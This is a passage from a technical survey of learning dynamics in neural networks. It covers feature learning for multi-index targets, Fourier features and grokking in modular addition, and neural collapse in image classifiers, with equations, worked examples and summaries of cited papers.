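| Alignment on the plateau | at least 0.75 | 0.986 |
| Refit error at the start | above 0.9999 | 0.829 |
| Refit error on the plateau | below 0.6001 | 0.455 |
| Holds for | most random starts | the mean of 50 starts |

The simulation doesn't test the theorem. Its target is a product, which the theorem excludes, and for two directions the theorem would require more than 64 inputs. Its other conditions may require enormous widths and exponentially small starting weights and step sizes, and Kumar says the result gives no practical bound on sample size. Both the theorem and the simulation use Gaussian inputs and the exact gradient averaged over all possible inputs, which no finite dataset provides. The simulation's results are averaged over starts, so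 they don't show that alignment and refit improved together in every run.

The main theorem isn't strictly about gradient flow either, because its proof follows discrete updates with a fixed step size. A companion theorem covers both gradient flow and discrete updates for SwiGLU networks, in which each hidden unit multiplies a SiLU gate by a linear function of the input, as in many language models. With small enough starting weights, the top eigenvector of the AGOP comes arbitrarily close to the target's subspace while the loss barely changes. This theorem applies to a broader class of targets than the main one, but it guarantees only one direction of the subspace, and whether the loss later falls remains unproved.

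According to the preprint, AI tools helped develop and write the proofs, which were checked but not formally verified. The simulations are easier to trust because anyone can repeat them.

### A subspace is not a set of neurons

A high alignment score shows that the network as a whole depends on the right directions, but individual neurons may not have specialized in x₁ or x₂. In the simulations with SiLU(x₁)x₂, many neurons continued to mix the two coordinates after the network had learned the plane they span.

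For products there is a good reason to mix them. A network whose neurons each respond to x₁ or x₂ alone can only compute a sum of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂, and the best such approximation to x₁x₂ is zero. Neurons along the diagonals do better, because

x₁x₂ = ¼[(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²].

Other targets can't be fit accurately by neurons aligned with two perpendicular axes in the plane. For (x₁² − 1)x₂, scaled to variance one, Kumar proves that the error is at least ¼ with any number of neurons if each neuron's component within the plane lies on one of two shared perpendicular axes. This rules out one arrangement of neurons but doesn't determine which arrangement training produces.

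Some targets have no preferred axes. The sum x₁² + x₂² doesn't change when the plane rotates, so the question of whether a neuron has found "the x₁ feature" has no answer. Even when a target has preferred axes, the eigenvectors of the AGOP don't always identify them. In the two-input example, the eigenvectors were the diagonals, although the natural network for that function has one neuron on each axis.

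### Why some subspaces take longer to find

How quickly a neuron finds the subspace depends largely on the simplest component of the target. With Gaussian inputs, any reasonable function splits into uncorrelated pieces called Hermite polynomials, which begin with t, (t² − 1)/√2 and (t³ − 3t)/√6. If hₖ is the polynomial of degree k, and u and w are unit vectors with overlap m = u·w, then

E[hₖ(u·x) hₖ(w·x)] = mᵏ.

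The push on a neuron comes from the derivative of this correlation with respect to m, so it is proportional to m^(k−1) while m is small. A random direction in d dimensions typically has an overlap of about 1/√d, so higher degrees push very weakly at the start. The lowest nonzero degree in the target, called the information exponent, therefore dominates.

The table shows how long m takes to grow from 1/√d to ½ when dm/dt = m^(k−1). The equation leaves out constants and the slowdown as m approaches one.

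| Lowest degree k | d = 100 | d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 98 |
| 4 | 48 | 4,998 |

The time grows only as the logarithm of the dimension for k = 2, but as its square root for k = 3 and in proportion to it for k = 4. Kumar credits 2021 work by Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath with establishing the role of the information exponent in high dimensions, for stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once. Rawal and DeWeese's escape time covers only targets with exponent one, because it requires a linear correlation between inputs and target.

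The network must also be able to respond to the target's lowest degree. A ReLU without a bias has no component of degree three, so a purely cubic target contributes nothing to the gradient at first. This is why Kumar's theorem requires biases.

When the target depends on several directions, its lowest-degree component may involve only some of them. The linear component of SiLU(x₁)x₂ accounts for about 12% of the target's variance and depends only on x₂. Another 70% comes from a multiple of x₁x₂, which has degree two and involves both directions. This makes the target fairly easy to learn, which probably helps explain why 200 updates were enough.

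Damian and colleagues require this degree-two signal. They assume that the average Hessian of the target, H = E[∇²y], has rank r, so that every relevant direction appears in it. For SiLU(x₁)x₂ before scaling, the two entries of H that pair x₁ with x₂ are ½ and the rest are zero, so H has rank two and the target meets the condition. A sum of pure cubics fails it because its average Hessian is zero. Damian and colleagues argue heuristically that, without this condition, some polynomials of degree p in a single direction require at least about d^(p/2) examples, however the network's gradient training is set up.

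### The neural feature ansatz

If a formula could give the features directly, there would be less reason to follow the path of training. One candidate is the neural feature ansatz, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed in 2024. It states that after training

W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ G^α

for some positive power α, where W₁ holds the first-layer weights and G is the AGOP. According to the ansatz, the first layer amplifies an input direction more if the whole network is more sensitive to it.

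For a balanced linear network the relation is exact, and with two layers the proof takes one line. Balance means W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ, so

G = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ = W₁ᵀW₁W₁ᵀW₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)²,

which gives α = ½. Tansley and colleagues extend this to L layers, with α = 1/L. They also show that if the network doesn't start balanced, weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks all the weights, makes the relation hold more and more closely as training continues.

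In their experiments, the best-fitting exponent was close to 1/L under stochastic gradient descent if the weights started balanced or the weight decay was strong enough. For one network with five linear layers, the cosine between the two matrices rose from 0.915 to 1.000 during training. Because the cosine was already high before training, a high cosine alone is weak evidence that training produced the match.

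The ansatz can fail even when a network fits its target perfectly. A network with two ReLU neurons and no biases can compute max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) only if one neuron points along x₁ and the other along x₂, so W₁ᵀW₁ is diagonal. The AGOP has eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues ¾ and ¼, so no positive power of it is diagonal.

Adding a third neuron with input weights (1, 1) and an output weight of zero makes the relation hold, with α = 1. So whether the ansatz holds can depend on weights that have no effect on the network's output.

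Tansley and colleagues also distinguish the AGOP from the quality of the fit. Adding a large constant to a function ruins the fit but leaves the AGOP unchanged. A function can also fit well when its AGOP is very different from the target's. The target cos(100x₁)/10 + x₂ is steep in x₁, so its AGOP gives x₁ about fifty times the weight of x₂, yet a network that computes only x₂ is off by less than 0.1 on average. An alignment score without a refit would be misleading in both cases.

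Even where the ansatz is exact, it explains less than the training dynamics do. In a balanced linear network, it holds throughout training, including at initialization, so it can't predict which features the network will learn or when. It relates the first layer to the function that the whole network computes, so one of the two has to be determined another way.

### An eigendecomposition in place of the path

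Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, start from the data, so their method can make predictions before training. They assume that the layers train one at a time and that each starts much smaller than the one before it. Let z be the representation that feeds into a layer, and let the labels have mean zero. For a short time, each neuron's weights w then approximately follow

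dw/dt = c₀u + c₁Cw, with u = E[y z] and C = E[y z zᵀ].

The constants c₀ and c₁ depend on the neuron's random initialization, and E is the average over the training set. The term with C multiplies the component of w along each eigenvector by e^(c₁λt), where λ is the eigenvalue. Since c₁ can be positive or negative, the components that grow most across neurons are those along the eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues.

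Neural Low-Degree Filtering computes these eigenvectors without solving the differential equation. It projects the representation onto u and the leading eigenvectors of C, passes the result through random weights and a nonlinearity, and repeats the procedure on the new representation for the next layer. It fits the output weights last. Each selected eigenvector gives the feature φ that maximizes |E[yφ²]| among features of a fixed norm, apart from those already chosen. Depth helps because a pattern of high degree in the input may have low degree in a later representation, where the same procedure can detect it.

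On CIFAR-10 images sorted into animals and vehicles, the method matched or beat networks trained layer by layer with gradient descent when there were few examples and few training steps. This supports the method as an approximation to early training, but it is weaker evidence for long runs, in which the neurons interact and the residual replaces the labels. In Kunin and colleagues' procedure, for example, a ranking by initial correlation predicts only the first neuron to activate.

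For the multi-index targets above, C in the first layer of the method equals the average Hessian H when the inputs are Gaussian and data is unlimited. For the scaled version of SiLU(x₁)x₂, H has eigenvalues of about 0.84 and −0.84 along the two diagonals of the (x₁, x₂) plane and zero elsewhere. One eigendecomposition therefore finds the plane that Kumar's networks took up to 200 updates to learn, so finding the subspace for this target doesn't require following the training path. The eigenvectors mix the two coordinates, as many of the networks' neurons did.

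For a sum of cubics, both u and C are zero. The eigenvectors of C computed from a finite dataset would then reflect sampling noise, so the first layer could not select the subspace. The method could keep every input direction and look for the signal in a later layer, but it would not have found the subspace in the first layer, as a two-layer network must. Kumar's theorem covers these targets and shows that gradient descent finds the subspace. Gradient descent uses the cubic correlations that the approximation drops, which are weak at first and grow as the neurons turn.

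## Modular addition: predicting which frequencies a network learns

Researchers choose the useful features of a multi-index target in advance, but they found those for modular addition by examining the insides of trained networks. The task is to add two numbers a and b and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, as on a clock. With p = 5, for example, 3 + 4 gives 2. Each input is usually one-hot, meaning a list of p entries with a one at the number's position and zeros elsewhere, so the encoding doesn't show that 3 is next to 4. The p possible answers are treated as separate classes.

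Networks trained on modular addition arrange the numbers on a circle. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, credit this finding to several studies from 2023, including one by Neel Nanda and others. A neuron's weights, plotted against the input number, form a cosine wave called a Fourier feature. Its frequency k is the number of full cycles between 0 and the modulus p. He, Wang and colleagues trained 512 ReLU neurons on all 529 pairs for p = 23, and each neuron ended up with a single frequency. Together the neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies (k and p − k give the same waves). Kunin and colleagues cite studies that found similar features in large pretrained language models doing arithmetic.

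### How cosine waves add numbers

With p = 5 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 72° apart on the circle, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. Their angles add up to 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, the position of 2. Adding the angles gives 3 + 4 mod 5 without a separate step to take the remainder, because a full turn returns to the same point.

To score a candidate answer c, the network can use the cosine of the angle between c and the sum, cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). For 3 + 4 the scores are:

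| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| k = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to rank the right answer first, and a second widens the gap between it and the other answers. In a comparison by He and colleagues with 128 neurons of fixed size, the loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.03 with four, and below 10⁻¹⁴ with all 11.

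A neuron can compute the cosine of a sum by squaring. Let ω = 2πk/p, and suppose the neuron squares cos(ωa + φ₁) + cos(ωb + φ₂). The square contains the product

2 cos(ωa + φ₁) cos(ωb + φ₂) = cos(ω(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(ω(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂).

If the neuron's output weight for answer c is cos(ωc + ψ), multiplying it by the first term on the right gives ½cos(ω(a + b − c) + φ₁ + φ₂ − ψ), plus a term in a + b + c. When ψ = φ₁ + φ₂, a condition called phase alignment, the phases cancel and every neuron with this frequency contributes the same useful score. The unwanted terms still depend on the phases, so they average out over neurons whose phases are spread evenly.

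He and colleagues use the same weights for both inputs, so φ₁ = φ₂ and alignment means that the output phase is twice the input phase. Their trained neurons closely followed this rule. With shared weights, alignment also removes the phases from some unwanted terms, which then add to the scores of 2a and 2b. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, with both frequencies equally represented, the scores become proportional to 1.5 for the right answer, 0.25 for 1 and 3, and −1 for 0 and 4.

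A ReLU can be split into an odd part and an even part, and the even part plays the same role as a squaring function. When He and colleagues replaced the ReLU in the trained network with a square or an absolute value, accuracy stayed at 100%. When they used a cube or a linear function, which have no even part, accuracy fell to about 4%, roughly chance.

### The strongest frequency first

Kunin and colleagues predict the order in which frequencies appear by using an encoding that makes some frequencies stronger than others. They start from a template, a list of p numbers with mean zero, and represent a by shifting the template cyclically by a places. The target is the template shifted by a + b. Any template is a sum of cosine waves, and the size |x̂ₖ| of its Fourier coefficient at frequency k determines how strong that frequency is in the data.

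Their network has squaring neurons with separate weights for the two inputs, and trains on all pairs with the squared loss from small weights. In their Alternating Gradient Flows procedure, a dormant neuron turns to increase its utility. Here the utility splits into one term per frequency. If Aₖ, Bₖ and Cₖ are the amplitudes of frequency k in the neuron's two sets of input weights and its output weights, and the phases align, then the utility is proportional to

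Σ |x̂ₖ|³ Aₖ Bₖ Cₖ.

Kunin and colleagues prove that if p is odd and the coefficients all differ in size, a neuron of fixed length has the greatest utility when it contains only the strongest frequency, with aligned phases. To simplify the procedure, which activates neurons one at a time, they then assume that a group of such neurons activates together. Six neurons are enough to fit that frequency completely, which removes it from the residual and removes its term from the remaining neurons' utility. The process then repeats with the next strongest frequency.

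After each step, the loss equals the sum of |x̂ₖ|²/p over the frequencies the network has not yet learned. The paper's example uses p = 20, 18 neurons, and a template made of frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5.

| Frequency learned | Coefficient | Loss afterwards | Lower bound on the wait (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | 6.56 | |
| 1 | 10 | 1.56 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.31 | 8 |
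| 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 64 |

The bound on the wait is inversely proportional to the cube of the coefficient, so halving a coefficient multiplies the bound by eight. It is also inversely proportional to the length of the longest dormant neuron. The last column assumes that this length is the same at the start of each wait, but dormant neurons usually grow from one wait to the next, so the real waits can have quite different ratios. The bound also omits the time neurons take to align. The predicted loss levels are therefore much more precise than the predicted times. When Kunin and colleagues ran their procedure numerically from the network's own starting weights, it closely matched gradient descent.

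The theorem doesn't strictly cover this example because p is even. It requires an odd p to avoid the special frequency p/2, but this template doesn't contain that frequency, so the exception looks harmless.

After the first drop, the network outputs a single cosine wave shifted by a + b. Comparing that wave with the 20 shifted templates already identifies the right sum for every pair. The later frequencies make the output a better copy of the template, and this refinement takes up most of the training time.

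Kunin and colleagues also state that the utility has no other local maxima, which appears to be a mistake. Take a neuron that contains only frequency 3, and move 1% of its squared length to frequency 1. The utility from frequency 3 falls to 0.985 of its former value, and frequency 1, whose cubed coefficient is eight times larger, adds only 0.008. The total falls, so a neuron can settle on the weaker frequency. This will rarely happen, because when the three amplitudes are equal and the phases align, each amplitude grows at a rate proportional to |x̂ₖ|³A², and frequency 3 outgrows frequency 1 only if it starts more than eight times as large. The network is therefore very likely to learn the strongest frequency first, but the starting weights could in principle change the order.

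### When all frequencies are equally strong

The one-hot encoding is a template with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Its Fourier coefficients all have the same size, which violates the assumption that they are distinct. Each frequency would lower the loss by the same amount, and the bound gives the same waiting time for all of them, so nothing in the data favors learning one before another. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, finds the same tie for odd p in an energy function that plays the role of the utility, where every frequency is a local maximum of the same height. For even p, the frequency p/2, whose weights alternate in sign, has a maximum twice as high.

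The starting weights must then break the tie. He and colleagues analyse how, for squaring neurons trained on all pairs with the cross-entropy loss. While the weights are small, the network gives nearly equal probability to every answer, and neither the neurons nor the frequencies within a neuron affect each other. For one frequency in one neuron, let α and β be the amplitudes in the input and output weights, and let D = 2φ − ψ be the phase misalignment. Then approximately

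dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D,

dβ/dt = pα² cos D,

dD/dt = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D.

(The paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its own equations for the two phases give a plus.) Under the third equation D moves towards zero, and under the first two the amplitudes grow faster as D shrinks. α²β sin D stays constant, so the phases align as the amplitudes grow. If α and β start equal and D starts at 90°, β has grown only 1.8-fold by the time D has fallen to about 6°, so the phases align while the neuron is still tiny.

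Once the phases have aligned, β grows at a rate roughly proportional to β², so small differences between frequencies become large. Suppose two frequencies in the same neuron start with aligned phases and amplitudes of 1 and 0.9. By the time the first has grown a hundredfold, the second has grown only about ninefold. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, where the ticket is a frequency's starting amplitude and misalignment.

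The proof of phase alignment assumes that each neuron starts with exactly one frequency, at the same small amplitude in both layers. The proof of competition between frequencies allows a neuron to start with many, but all at the same amplitude. The frequency with the smallest misalignment then dominates with high probability. Ordinary random weights satisfy neither assumption, although the same patterns appeared in experiments that used them.

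The proofs also cover only early training with squaring neurons. He and colleagues mostly used ReLU in their experiments because squaring neurons often train unstably, with a few well-aligned ones outgrowing the rest. With ReLU, the frequencies don't separate completely because the gradient also has components at some multiples of a neuron's main frequency. The component at r times that frequency falls as 1/r².

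In principle, this analysis lets a researcher predict a neuron's final frequency from its starting weights. The prediction for the whole network is less informative, because 512 randomly initialized neurons will almost certainly cover all 11 equally likely frequencies.

### From clocks to other groups

Modular addition forms a group, which is a set with a rule for combining its elements in which every combination can be undone. Shuffles of four cards also form a group, but unlike in modular addition, the order in which they are combined matters. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to every finite group.

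For a general group, the counterpart of a frequency is an irreducible representation. A representation assigns a matrix to each group element so that multiplying the matrices reproduces the group's rule. This sense of the word is unrelated to hidden activations. A representation is irreducible if its matrices can't all be split into smaller blocks in the same way. For modular addition, each of these matrices is a single complex number on the unit circle, and the irreducible representations are the Fourier waves.

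The main theorem assumes random initial weights that mix all the irreducible representations at unequal strengths, instead of the February paper's special initializations. Each neuron almost surely converges to one irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate. Its Fourier coefficients, which are now matrices, converge to rank one and satisfy a matrix version of phase alignment.

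The theorem also assumes that each weight vector stays at unit length and that the output scale stays fixed at a small value, and it uses an approximate loss that is accurate only for small outputs. This approximation is guaranteed to track the real loss only for a finite time, whereas the convergence result applies in the limit of infinite time. A second stage of training freezes the features and increases the output scale, which brings the loss to zero if the features already give the right answer the highest score. He and colleagues prove that the features do this for groups where order doesn't matter, and rely on experiments for other groups.

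In the same paper, they compare the energy of different representations with how often neurons learn them. In networks trained on the group of permutations of four objects, neurons learned higher-dimensional representations more often, although a ranking by energy would favour lower-dimensional ones, which can reach higher energy. They attribute this to the random initialization, which gives more total weight to representations with more coefficients.

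### Grokking

The networks described so far trained on every pair, so these results don't show whether a network can add pairs it has never seen. When researchers hold some pairs back, test accuracy sometimes rises long after training accuracy has reached 100%. This delayed rise is called grokking, which He and colleagues trace to 2022 work by Power and others.

In their February paper, they trained on 75% of the pairs for p = 23, with strong weight decay. When training accuracy reached 100%, test accuracy was already around 70%, but the network was right only on test pairs (a, b) whose mirror image (b, a) was in the training set, because it treats a + b and b + a identically. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies from each neuron, and the test loss fell sharply. From about step 10,000, a slow cleanup brought test accuracy towards 100%.

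Tian divides grokking in two-layer networks into three stages, with a calculation for each.

During lazy learning, the output layer fits the training labels using hidden features that are still almost random. Once the fit is perfect, no error remains to change the hidden weights. Weight decay keeps the output weights slightly short of a perfect fit, and the remaining error carries information about the labels. When weight decay is small, this error is proportional to it. Tian's networks, with p = 71 and 2,048 hidden neurons, were trained on 40% of the pairs and grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not with zero.

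**Independent feature learning.** This remaining error pushes each neuron separately uphill on the energy

E(w) = ½ ‖Yᵀσ(Xw)‖²,

where X holds the training inputs, Y holds the labels with their means subtracted, and σ is the activation function. The energy is high when the neuron's activations correlate with the labels. With all pairs and squaring neurons, its local maxima are the single frequencies. Tian proves that a random sample of about p log p pairs, up to a constant factor, preserves these maxima. The required share of the data is then proportional to (log p)/p, which falls by a factor of about 3.6 between p = 23 and p = 127. The boundary between memorizing and generalizing in Tian's experiments closely follows this trend.

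**Interactive feature learning.** As neurons learn features, they begin to affect each other's gradients, and neurons with similar activations push each other apart. Once the network has learned some of the frequencies, the energy has local maxima only at the missing ones. Kunin and colleagues' procedure similarly removes learned frequencies from the residual, but in their procedure the template's coefficients also determine which frequency the network learns next.

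The learning rate matters near the boundary. With p = 127 and 20% of the pairs, Tian's networks, trained with the Adam optimizer, learned Fourier features at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002. At 0.005 they reached a memorizing solution, which had higher energy. Choosing the solution with the highest energy would therefore predict the wrong features for the two smaller learning rates.

Tian's first stage doesn't quite match the February experiment, where the hidden layer was no longer random by the end of memorization because the neurons had already begun to concentrate on single frequencies. The two setups use different losses, shares of the data and amounts of weight decay, so each account may be right about its own network. Tian also notes that delayed generalization can have more than one cause. For instance, with small starting weights, the hidden layer receives a clear signal early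 and may not need weight decay to start learning features.

### The same features without a training path

Margin maximization explains the trained network without following its training. He et al. describe 2023 work by Morwani et al. that finds the weights with the largest average margin under a limit on their size, and uses them to explain the features in trained networks. The average margin is the right answer's score minus the mean score of all answers. He et al. show that for small weights, minimizing the cross-entropy loss is approximately the same as maximizing this margin, so gradient flow initially moves towards the same goal. Margin maximization can explain why single frequencies are a good solution, but it doesn't predict which one appears first or how long it takes. The results for shuffles also suggest that random starting weights affect how many neurons learn each feature, which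 a calculation of the best solution leaves out.

Finding cosine waves in a trained network is weak evidence that gradient flow explains them, because kernel machines learn the same features by a quite different method. He et al. cite work by Mallinar et al. on grokking in models that fit a kernel predictor, compute its average gradient outer product (AGOP), use that matrix to reweight the inputs, and fit again. These models learn Fourier features for modular arithmetic with no hidden weights and no gradient descent on a network.

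Kunin and colleagues' prediction of the order in which the network learns frequencies gives a better test because researchers can change the template. If they swapped the coefficients of frequencies 1 and 5 in the example, the network should learn frequency 5 first, and the loss should still plateau at 1.56 and then at 0.31.

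## Image classifiers late in training: neural collapse

An image classifier often labels all its training images correctly long before training ends. After that, the loss keeps falling and the last hidden layer keeps changing. Here, an image's feature is the whole vector h that this layer computes for it. The features of the training images in each class gather at one point, and the points for different classes spread out until the angle between every pair is the same. Researchers call this neural collapse.

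### What researchers measure

Papyan, Han and Donoho first described the pattern in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). They trained image classifiers with the cross-entropy loss well past the point of zero training error and observed four changes:

- each feature approaches the mean of its class
- the class means, measured from the average of all features, approach equal lengths and equal angles
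- the output weights for each class line up with that class's mean
- the network's answer becomes the class with the nearest mean

With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means approaches −1/(C − 1). The angle is 180° for two classes, 120° for three and about 96° for ten. A fully collapsed layer uses C − 1 directions equally, so with ten equally common classes its effective rank is 9, however many neurons it has.

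The usual measure of within-class spread is tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C, where Σ_W is the covariance of the features around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, † denotes the pseudoinverse, and C is the number of classes. This measure ignores spread in directions where the class means don't differ. For example, suppose two classes have means (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and each class has a variance of 0.04 along the first coordinate and 0.25 along the second. The measure is 0.02, and the larger variance along the second coordinate doesn't contribute to it.

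*Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss* (Han, Papyan and Donoho, 2022) found the same four changes with the squared loss, using five image datasets and three standard architectures. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test, in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*. They planned 3,888 training runs across two architectures, three datasets and six optimizers, and kept those that reached high training accuracy. The table shows how far three of the measures fell from their starting values in one set of runs on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images.

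| Optimizer | Within-class spread | Departure from equal angles | Mismatch of weights and means |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | −99.3% | −63.0% | −75.1% |
| Adam | −99.5% | −63.9% | −79.5% |
| AdamW | −97.2% | −32.4% | −45.2% |

In practice, collapse is therefore a matter of degree and depends on the optimizer. Zhao and colleagues also found that the nearest-mean rule held whenever training accuracy approached 100%, regardless of the other measures, so satisfying the rule is weak evidence of collapse.

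### Features as free variables

The simplest explanation ignores the layers that compute h and lets gradient flow move each feature directly. For one output w·h, the squared loss with a penalty ½λ‖h‖² on the feature gives

dh/dt = r w − λh, with r = y − w·h.

The residual r pushes the feature along the output weights w, and weight decay of strength λ pulls it towards zero. Now take two images with the same label y and let δ be the difference between their features. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

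dδ/dt = −(w·δ) w − λδ.

The loss and weight decay together shrink the part of δ along w at rate ‖w‖² + λ. The part perpendicular to w doesn't affect the output, so only weight decay shrinks it, at rate λ. With ‖w‖ = 1 and λ = 0.01, the part along w halves by time 0.69, but the perpendicular part is still at 37% of its starting size at time 100.

With several outputs, W has one row per class, and the features stop changing where λh = Wᵀr. There, each feature minimizes its own loss plus ½λ‖h‖² with W fixed. This objective has only one minimum and depends on the image only through its label, so features with the same label are identical, which is exact within-class collapse.

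*On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* (2022) shows that every global minimizer of the free-feature model is collapsed. At every other point where the gradient is zero, the loss curves downwards in some direction, so those points are not stable.

Without weight decay, the differences across the output weights never shrink under the squared loss. Under cross-entropy, the class means keep growing, so a fixed spread becomes small relative to them. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (Ji et al., 2021) shows that gradient flow collapses the features in this case even without weight decay. But the class means grow extremely slowly, which probably explains why Zhao and colleagues needed weight decay to see collapse in training runs of practical length.

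The model may also explain why two of their runs, with momentum 0.7 and 0.9 but otherwise the same settings, reached almost the same training loss but quite different degrees of collapse. Momentum β multiplies the effective step size by about 1/(1 − β), so the run with momentum 0.9 covered about three times as much gradient-flow time. The loss could have levelled off in both runs while weight decay had more of its effect still to come in the run with momentum 0.7.

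### Why AdamW looks different

Adam adds weight decay to the gradient before rescaling it for each weight, whereas AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step. To analyse the difference, Zhao and colleagues follow the sum of the output weight vectors over all classes, which must be zero under exact collapse if the weights stay bounded. The cross-entropy gradients for the different classes cancel in this sum because the predicted probabilities add up to one. Gradient flow with weight decay therefore shrinks the sum as e^(−λt), the same slow rate as for differences across w.

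For a simplified AdamW that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, Zhao and colleagues prove that the sum instead grows to a fixed nonzero size. They hold the features in the collapsed pattern and train only the output weights. With ten classes, each class's weight vector ends with one entry of 1/λ and nine of −1/λ, so the cosine between any two is 0.6 instead of −1/9.

This failure is less serious than it seems, because subtracting the average of the ten weight vectors from each of them restores the equal angles exactly. The average adds the same amount to every class's score, so it can't change a prediction. Some of the experiments fit this interpretation. Of each optimizer's best run, judged by how closely the weights matched the means, AdamW's came closest to equal angles but had the largest mismatch. When Zhao and colleagues moved gradually from AdamW's form of weight decay to Adam's,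 collapse improved smoothly and validation accuracy hardly changed.

### The central path

The equations so far treat the output weights w as given, but these weights train too. Han and colleagues split the squared loss into three parts, which come from spread within classes, class means that have not reached the equal-angle pattern, and output weights that differ from the best linear readout of the current features. In their experiments, the readout part became negligible early in training. The class-mean part fell fastest, so the class means mostly moved into the equal-angle pattern first, and the spread within classes shrank afterwards.

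They therefore study the central path, on which the output weights are always the best linear readout. They continue to treat the features as free variables, but drop weight decay and assume the features average to zero. They also continually rescale the features so that the within-class covariance stays the identity matrix. This rescaling doesn't change the predictions, because the best readout compensates for any invertible linear change of the features.

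Let ω₁, ω₂, … be the C − 1 nonzero singular values of the rescaled class means, divided by √C. Each measures how far apart the classes are in one direction, relative to the spread within them. The loss becomes

L = (1/2C) Σ 1/(1 + ωⱼ²),

and gradient flow gives, up to a constant factor,

dω/dt = ω/(1 + ω²)².

Every ω grows without limit, so the spread vanishes relative to the distance between classes. Larger values of ω slow down first, so smaller ones nearly catch up. If two values start at 1 and 0.5, the second has reached 4.99 by the time the first reaches 5. When all the values are equal, the class means have equal lengths and equal angles, so one equation produces both main features of collapse. Late in training, ω grows in proportion to the fourth root of time, so halving the relative spread requires training for about sixteen times as long in total.

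The result concerns only directions in which the class means differ, so it holds without weight decay. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) studies a related central-path flow for a loss that can include penalties on the features and output weights. It proves that within-class spread falls at every moment until it reaches zero.

### A kernel equation with a fast readout

Li and Huang (2026), in *Task-Driven Kernel Flows*, put weight decay back and follow the table K of inner products between the features of all the training images. Let Y hold the labels, Ŷ the network's outputs and R = Y − Ŷ the residuals, with one row per image. The feature equation then gives

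dK/dt = RŶᵀ + ŶRᵀ − 2λK.

The first two terms strengthen similarities that reduce the error, and the last shrinks all similarities equally. To obtain a closed equation, Li and Huang assume that the output weights, which have their own weight decay ρ, adapt so fast that they are always optimal for the current features. This gives Ŷ = K(K + ρI)⁻¹Y, so the right-hand side depends only on K and the labels.

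They call this a bold simplification. Measurements by Han and colleagues support it for squared-loss classifiers once training is under way. It is less plausible when the starting weights are small, because both layers then grow together.

At the resting point that minimizes the loss, K has the same eigenvectors as the label table YYᵀ. A direction with eigenvalue σ in the label table has eigenvalue

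k = √(ρσ/λ) − ρ

in K if σ exceeds ρλ, and zero otherwise. Take ten classes of 100 images each, with ρ = λ = 0.1. The label table has ten eigenvalues of 100, and the other 990 are zero. K therefore ends with ten eigenvalues of 9.9 and no others. All images in a class share one feature vector, and the ten vectors are perpendicular and equally long. Subtracting their average gives the equal-angle pattern.

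The formula also predicts when a class's feature vector is zero. With ρ = λ = 5, the threshold is 25 images, so the vector is zero for a class with 20 images and nonzero for a class with 100.

Li and Huang prove, without the fast-readout assumption, that K has rank at most C at any stable resting point. This follows from λh = Wᵀr, which makes every feature a combination of the C rows of W. Nam (2024), in *Inductive Bias from Layerwise Structure and Backpropagation in Neural Networks*, connects this low rank to how linear networks learn one mode at a time. When Li and Huang trained a kernel by gradient descent, its eigenvalues matched their formula, but they don't claim the formula holds exactly for networks with cross-entropy, batch normalization or attention.

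### The layers that must produce the features

The main objection to all these models is that they treat each image's features as free variables, when in a real network training on one image also changes the features of others. The free-feature model also contains no images, so it predicts the same collapse for correct and shuffled labels, and it predicts nothing about new images.

In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran report that a ResNet-18's features for test images did not collapse when the network was trained on CIFAR-10. They also found that, in several settings, stronger collapse on the training set went with worse performance on test images or on a new task.

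The decay term is easier to justify. In a ReLU network without biases, h scales as the L-th power of the weights when L weight matrices come before it, so weight decay shrinks h at rate Lλ. This has the same form as the model's decay term.

Proofs that include the layers are a stronger reply. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, study a three-layer network whose first two layers are in the mean-field regime. They prove a bound on within-class spread in terms of the loss and its gradient, so the spread is small wherever both are small. Gradient flow on the squared loss reaches such points. For data whose classes are well separated, the test loss also vanishes. These results don't cover the angles between classes. Zhao and colleagues also cite 2024 work on collapse in wide networks trained with weight decay, and note that such proofs apply to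 nearly optimal solutions of simplified models.

### When the subspace stops moving

Once the output weights align with the class means, the push Wᵀr on every feature lies in the subspace spanned by the centred class means. The free-feature equation then keeps that subspace fixed, and any component of a feature outside it decays because it receives no push.

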